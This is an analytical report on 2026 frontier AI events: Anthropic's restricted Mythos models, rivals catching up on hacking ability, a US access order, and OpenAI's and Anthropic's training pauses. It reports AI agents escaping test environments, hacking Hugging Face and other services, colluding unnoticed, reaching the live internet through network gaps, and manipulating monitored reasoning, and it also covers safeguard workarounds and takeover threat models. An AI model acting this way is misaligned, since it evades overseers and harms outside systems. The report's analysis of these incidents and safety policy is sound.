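Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its skill at programming and reasoning, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail and wrote many of the exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system).

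One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Independent tests supported the general picture. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for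 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was an easy target because no staff defended it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Project Glasswing

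In the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests, Anthropic said it decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new ones on a less capable Opus model first, and eventually to let ordinary customers use models as strong as Mythos Preview.

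Meanwhile, Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most of the 11 launch partners were large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and CrowdStrike. The others included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement. Google competes with Anthropic at the frontier, so at least one rival had access to the model despite the restriction.

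Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A restricted release can therefore still earn money, though from fewer customers.

Anthropic did not say how many months its lead would last, but it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. It thought that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially in months, so its lead could end well before that work was finished. Anthropic cited the danger both to justify holding back the model and as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

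### When other models caught up

The table shows when evaluators published comparable results. Unless otherwise noted, each result is the number of attempts in which a model finished the 32-step attack.

| Result published | Model | Who could use it | Result | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Selected users | 3 of 10 | – |
| 30 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Public, through OpenAI | 2 of 10 | 3 weeks |
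| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Selected users | 6 of 10 | – |
| By 23 July | Four public closed models | Public, through their developers | Up to 7 of 10 | 3.5 months |
| 23 July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Anyone, once the weights were out | 1 of 10 | 3.5 months |
| About September | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Anyone | Similar to Mythos Preview, on other tests | 5 months |
| 8 December | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, from 4 November | Similar to Claude Mythos 5, on newer simulations | 8 months |

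OpenAI took about three weeks to catch up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described the head start promised to defenders as "disappearing faster than expected", and noted that GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks. By May, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A difference between two and three successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance. As with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI was presumably close to finishing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its announcement.

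The release of GPT-5.5 did not give everyone the full ability, because a company that runs its own model can monitor users and block requests. The evaluators turned off such safeguards on American closed models to measure what the models could do. Nobody can impose these safeguards on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The arrival of comparable open-weight models therefore matters more to defenders than the release of GPT-5.5.

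That date depends on how close a match has to be. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack in only one of ten attempts in joint British and American tests. That result is weak evidence by itself, because a model with a true success rate of one in four would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 24 per cent of the time. But Kimi K3 also averaged only 17 steps. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 had matched part of Mythos Preview's ability after three and a half months, and GLM-5.3 matched roughly all of it after about five.

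The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had warned in July that its usual estimate of the gap, four to seven months, did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 repeated it within that time. Anthropic's forecast was vague but right, and the most capable closed rival arrived much sooner than the open-weight ones.

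### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot faced a similar decision in October 2026. It wanted to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not limit access to chosen users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company instead removed hacking material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent after the removal. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

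The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model had gained over the old one. That makes sense if hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. A developer could remove much more of that ability only by making the model worse at programming, which is what customers want it for.

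In December the AI Security Institute compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi finished the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close but failed. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to modify it or trick it into helping.

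Neither model broke into the hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so. The newest closed models were still ahead, but Moonshot had made roughly the June level of capability available to everyone five months after Anthropic restricted it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026.

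### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A head start helps defenders only if they repair software before attackers can find the same flaws. Anthropic reported the three flaws it used as its main examples to the software's maintainers, who had issued fixes by the day of the announcement. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let Anthropic prove later what it had known without giving attackers the details.

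By November, repairs were far behind discoveries. VulnCheck, a security firm, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, so about 4 per cent were marked as fixed seven months after the announcement and about two months after GLM-5.3 had shown comparable skill.

These counts may understate how useful the programme was. A repair to a popular browser protects far more people than one to an obscure program, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger did not yet show as fixed. The flaws also existed before Anthropic looked for them, so each repair is a gain. But the ledger suggests that a model can find flaws much faster than people can check the reports, write repairs and test them. A model can help with that work too, but maintainers still have to decide whether to trust the repairs.

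Slow repairs also limit what a longer head start would have achieved. If all 217 repairs came in the seven months after the announcement, maintainers completed about 31 a month. Another six months at that rate would have added fewer than 200 repairs, while thousands of reports were open. Doubling the repair rate over the original seven months would have added slightly more. Anthropic's $4 million in donations went towards this problem, but that was far less than the $100 million in free use of the model.

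### The government order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had developed the Fable models to make Mythos-level ability more widely available, with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had therefore withheld this level of ability from general customers for nine weeks.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also reported the shutdown.

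*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that it believed had prompted the order, in which someone had got Fable 5 to identify a few minor, known flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) names GPT-5.5 as one of the models Anthropic had in mind.

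This is the marginal-risk argument again. If Anthropic was right about the demonstration, taking Fable 5 away protected very little. The argument would fail if the same trick also unlocked Fable 5's more advanced skills. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government, had found no method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. It also suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to such tricks. Outsiders could not tell how serious this trick was without seeing the government's evidence.

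The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 19 days, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had added a new classifier, a program that screens use of the model, to block attempts at writing exploits.

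The order applied only to Anthropic, so its competitors could keep selling. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point lower on the Epoch index. That gap equals about three weeks of progress at the usual rate, roughly as long as the shutdown lasted. The interruption doesn't seem to have set Anthropic back for long, since it shared first place on the index in October and briefly led it in November. A shutdown of several months might have hurt Anthropic more, because customers could have rebuilt their products around a rival's model.

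### Restricted release and delayed training

Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public. By May the AI Security Institute had received a newer version, which finished the 32-step attack twice as often as the first version and was the only model to complete a second simulation. Anthropic may have trained that version before April, but Mythos 5 followed in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. A company can also use a restricted model in its own research, and restricting customers' access does not prevent accidents during that work. As written, the June order went further, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

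Delaying the training of Mythos Preview would have postponed those internal risks, and there would have been no model to steal. But Anthropic would also have had no model to give to defenders, and OpenAI would still have released GPT-5.5 in April. When a dangerous ability is also useful for defence and a rival is about to have it anyway, training the model and restricting access to it can be safer than waiting. Like other arguments from marginal risk, this one is much weaker for loss of control than for misuse.

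Rivals' progress is also a weaker argument against restricting a model's release than against stopping training. A developer that restricts a model gives up some revenue and user feedback but keeps its technical lead. The benefit of restricting it still ends when a competitor releases something similar. Anthropic held its model back for nine weeks (*D*), and OpenAI was about three weeks behind (*L*). The hold therefore delayed the first public model of this kind by at most about three weeks, although it delayed public access to Anthropic's own model by nine.

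Restricting the release might also have slowed companies that rely on distillation, but any effect was too small to detect. GLM-5.3 took about five months to catch up, within the range the AI Security Institute had measured for earlier, publicly available models. These companies could have distilled GPT-5.5 instead, and Fable 5 after June. Denying them outputs to train on would probably have required OpenAI to restrict its model too.

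Anthropic has since extended this approach. In October it replaced the single programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members to one of these, called Specialized Access. It held back general releases again in November. Martin reports that in December it blocked all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research.

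## OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

Anthropic kept training stronger models while it withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI twice paused some of its training in August and September 2026. Both pauses were short and followed failures in OpenAI's own systems.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been cooperating for months, apparently without employees noticing. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the agents were pursuing high test scores rather than a long-term plan.

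Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It also slowed Astra's release, as Axios reported that day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

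On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

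OpenAI did not reply when Shepparton News asked when the two weeks began. The Associated Press dates the first halt to July, possibly because it counts from the restrictions that followed the attack.

Each piece of halted work could restart once it met new security requirements, with priority given to safety and alignment research. OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for models above a certain capability level. If the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

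The monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On a fixed budget, the company could do about 17 per cent less of that work (1 − 1/1.2), a loss of about two months' work over a year. A rival without such monitoring would avoid this loss, so competition gives developers a reason to skimp on permanent safeguards as well as to avoid pauses.

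Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a smaller, earlier step. The company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions, then restored limited access with new monitoring.

### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained its reaction by saying that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to proceed, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect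 any successful attempt.

OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This was much broader than the August pause, which covered only some reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the broader pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the chatbot incident, but the full pause may have lasted only about six of those days.

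OpenAI would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its defences with simulated attacks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments in these tests. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the pause also helped protect outsiders.

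The pause did not cover OpenAI's less capable models, and the company held its developer conference on 29 September as usual. The day before, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear power, as a goal it had not yet reached.

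Since the restart, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without internet access. By November it could also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

### Anthropic's changes of pace

OpenAI's August announcement made Anthropic seem like the company that would not slow down. Four days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

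About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused some training. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company had stopped work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of the work by 1 September.

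Anthropic added a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, despite competition from other developers.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses probably overlapped, since Anthropic's lasted several weeks and fell between late July and the end of August. If so, the industry's two closest rivals were holding back at the same time, and the public learned of it only afterwards. The companies may not have known about each other's pause either. In a stag hunt, knowing would have given each more reason to keep holding back.

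Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI's pauses were far less predictable than Adler wanted. Nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which events would stop its training, or for how long. OpenAI did not give a start date for the two-week pause or for its largest training run. It publicly described the September restart on 23 October, about three weeks later. A rival that had promised to stay paused as long as OpenAI did would not have known when its promise ended.

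Outsiders could verify only part of what OpenAI did. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but according to Reuters, the two groups had not checked the repairs.

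Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about the August pause. She argued that pacing does not mean a fixed delay, and that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. This suits problems of unknown difficulty, but rivals cannot easily predict how long such a pause will last. A shared, public test for restarting would partly address both concerns, because rivals would know what had to happen first, even if not how long it would take.

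### What OpenAI's leaders said about competition

In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI justified the slowdown entirely by the state of its own models and safeguards, and did not make the pause depend on rivals. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

Pachocki developed this view in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". One reason was that OpenAI checked its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and this method was becoming less reliable. Newer models can manipulate that reasoning and can do more without writing any.

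Pachocki said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The essay also contains much of the argument from competition. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had sought enormous computing power because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. OpenAI now focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". Yet he stressed that he was not recommending a great acceleration as the right collective choice, so his reasoning is much like that of a company in a prisoner's dilemma.

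Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI systems. Kahn finds this circular, because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. The argument is not strictly circular, since a company could use a well-controlled model to protect others from a badly controlled one. But it depends on OpenAI being able to control the defensive model, which the incidents had put in doubt. Pachocki also warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

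He also thought safety research had depended heavily on more capable models. For example, researchers could not have monitored a model's written reasoning before reasoning models existed. This supports the worry that a long pause would also hold back safety work.

Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) cites an 11 September Bloomberg report that Sam Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. The pauses, by contrast, were unilateral. By the end of November, OpenAI was saying that they had hurt it competitively and arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

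OpenAI's political record gives some reason to doubt its support for binding rules. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. But in August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training.

### Did the pauses cost OpenAI its position?

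The timeline shows the pauses beside the main releases and rankings:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| July | Restricts research after the Hugging Face incident | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| August | Announces the first pause on the 18th | Anthropic pauses some training around this time |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | – |
| 20 September to 1 October | Second pause | – |
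| October | Astra shares first place on the Epoch index | Claude Opus 5.5 shares first place, Gemini 4 Argon is close behind, Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 9 November | Astra is five points behind | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties Fable 5.2 | – |

OpenAI released a leading model 16 days after announcing the first pause, and matched the best public model about seven weeks after the second. It did not visibly lose its place at the frontier because of either pause.

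A loss of the expected size would have been too small to see, however. The two pauses lasted at most about 25 days in total. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, that is worth

14 × 25 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 point

Even if OpenAI had lost every day of both pauses, the loss would have been too small to detect in the rankings, because the uncertainty in a single model's score can be several times as large.

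The rankings also cover only public models. In early September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved a mathematical conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. If the pauses delayed that model or its successors, outsiders could not have measured the delay. OpenAI did report "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, but gave no figures.

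OpenAI did not visibly lose customers. By 11 September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that is short of computing power may lose less by pausing some training, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers if the same chips suit both jobs. But Astra attracted those customers between the two pauses, so the episode provides little evidence of how they would react to a long gap between models.

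The effect on funding is equally hard to judge, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price that could have fallen when it announced a pause. Nolan reported in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars.

The pauses may even have helped OpenAI keep staff. Several senior safety employees had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. He expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment internally to affect how long future pauses last.

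This record is consistent with the idea that a company can pause for less time than its lead without falling behind, because a pause of one or two weeks is much shorter than the usual gap between leading American companies. It provides almost no evidence about a six-month pause. It also cannot show how rivals respond to one company's restraint, since Anthropic had slowed down for its own reasons.

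### Stopping after an incident and stopping in advance

A company gains from a pause if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the company's systems have a serious fault, *r* is the share of the resulting danger that the pause would remove, *H* is the harm the company would otherwise suffer, and *C* is the harm from stopping, including lost ground to rivals. Suppose that before any incident, managers put *p* at 5 per cent and *r* at 20 per cent because they would not know where to look. The pause would then reduce the expected harm by 1 per cent of *H*. After an incident, they know that the fault exists and roughly where it is, so *p* is close to 100 per cent and *r* might be 80 per cent. The same pause would now reduce the expected harm by about 80 per cent of *H*. The numbers are invented to illustrate how an incident can justify a pause even when *C* has not changed.

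Rivals' progress is also a weaker argument against pausing after an incident. If a security gap lets OpenAI's agents escape and attack other companies, closing it reduces that danger whatever Anthropic or Google does. But a developer that pauses because a future capability might be dangerous gains less if a rival will soon build it.

A known fault also makes it easier to decide when to restart. In September OpenAI could repair the gap, test its defences by attacking them, and resume within days. The delay to its largest training run was closer to a pause made in advance, because the run had not failed and OpenAI held it back until it had more evidence of alignment. The company set no start date for the run, and no single repair could have been enough to justify starting it.

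Several companies also had incidents at about the same time. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system during testing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). When rivals face similar problems, each can expect the others to spend time on repairs too, so stopping puts it at less of a competitive disadvantage.

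But a company that waits for an incident before acting is relying on being able to recover from its first serious failure. Nolan quotes the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon, who welcomed the pauses but wanted developers to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything.

OpenAI stopped much more of its work in September, after an agent reached a public chatbot, than it had after the far more harmful attack on Hugging Face. It had written down what had to be true for training to be safe, and the September incident showed that one of these assumptions was false. This suggests that a developer that publishes such assumptions in advance, and promises to stop when one fails, can justify pausing after a near miss, without waiting for a disaster.

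## Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a slowdown. It said no incident had prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI paused training because its own systems had failed. Dario Amodei described Anthropic's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

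More than 100 technical employees are also moving to safety work from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the group includes several of the company's most senior capabilities leads, and that dozens of other staff had moved in the preceding months.

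Anthropic had already stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved its classifiers for detecting misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Finally, it promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called this wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

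Some news reports confused these measures. Johnson, for example, describes the six weeks as a pause in releasing the latest model, but the six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain. The release pause covers models that Anthropic has finished.

Customers kept access to Anthropic's current models during the delay, and researchers could keep testing new methods and improving models that they had already pretrained. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one generation of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later training stages anyway. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a sham delay. Outsiders can't tell whether it was real without seeing Anthropic's original schedule.

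### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In September Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer researchers almost endless material.

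He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

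The argument about research material is reasonable for alignment experiments, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has made a similar point. It is less convincing for other safety work. Anthropic is using part of its six-week delay to secure model weights. Companies could also have worked on that in 2023, although a stolen model would have done less harm then. The argument also doesn't show when to slow down, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Amodei needs the evidence of growing danger to explain why he would not wait another year.

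His warning about a botnet implies a date between about March and September 2027. If he is right, Anthropic has very little time, and delaying dangerous capabilities by a few days helps only if the company uses the months before that date much better than it otherwise would.

### Why he rejects a full stop

Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

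The concern about authoritarian states rules out a long halt by democratic countries alone, but it still allows a joint stop that ends before they lose their lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Delaying the benefits of AI would harm people who need them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the slower development that Amodei supports would also delay the benefits, and a catastrophe could destroy them permanently.

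Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic decides that nobody can build AI safely, but that condition is hard to meet. A company could believe that building AI within two years would be reckless and still think that safe AI would be possible after ten more years of research. Amodei's condition would not require that company to stop, though Anthropic's safety policy has separate triggers for delay.

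The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from a similar timetable. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The race to the top

Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory behind his "race to the top". In this theory, other companies copy a careful company's practices to compete for staff and customers. They can also adopt its safety methods once it publishes them, and its reports help the public oversee AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the race means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

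The spread of safety policies after Anthropic's first one is some evidence that companies copy each other, though weaker practices can spread the same way. Mowshowitz also suspects that some applicants praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, so other companies may overestimate its importance.

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In October he cited its decisions to hold Mythos back for four months and to turn away companies controlled from China, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Only nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, so the four months presumably began when Anthropic had a working model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

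The main difficulty with the strategy is that leading also speeds up the field, which Amodei concedes. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts this.

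A simple inequality shows what each side has to believe. Suppose Anthropic has a probability *q* of building superintelligence first if it stays in the race. Let *d* be how much likelier its AI is to turn out well than a rival's, *u* the improvement that its example causes in rivals, and *a* the harm from speeding everyone up. Staying in the race improves the overall odds if

*qd* + (1 − *q*)*u* > *a*

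RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with an example in which the chance of success is 80 per cent if Anthropic builds the technology and 60 per cent if anyone else does, so *d* is 20 percentage points. If *q* is one half and *u* is 4 points, the left side is 12 points. Anthropic's racing then does good only if the extra speed lowers everyone's odds by less than 12 points.

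When Amodei claims that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, he is in effect claiming that *a* is smaller than the left side. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and each developer is likely to overestimate its own *d*. The November measures at least slightly reduce *a* without requiring Anthropic to leave the race.

### How much time the measures buy

Lifland's median estimate for the six-week training delay is two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The waiting periods have a larger effect. The table combines his estimates for two milestones with Gould and Bostock's estimates for superintelligence.

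| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day wait. Amodei proposes the longer one as a legal requirement for every frontier developer. In his figures, Lifland assumes that developers keep to the waits the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Anthropic has promised less than that, because its wait is an experiment that it could end. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous.

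These figures are most useful as estimates for a developer that follows the rule, or for the whole frontier if every leading developer follows it. When one company follows it alone, its lead over its nearest rival limits how much later the first superintelligence arrives. Suppose Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its own superintelligence by 37 days. If OpenAI is 10 days behind, the first superintelligence arrives at most 10 days later, and if the two are level, it arrives no later. In mid-November, their best public models were roughly tied.

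Even if every company followed it, the 14-day wait would be short compared with most forecasts of the time until superintelligence. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests that without a slowdown the median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028, about 14 months after Anthropic's announcement. Another 37 days would lengthen that period by less than a tenth. Gould and Bostock point out that even a 60-day wait would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

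### Why six weeks shrink to a few days

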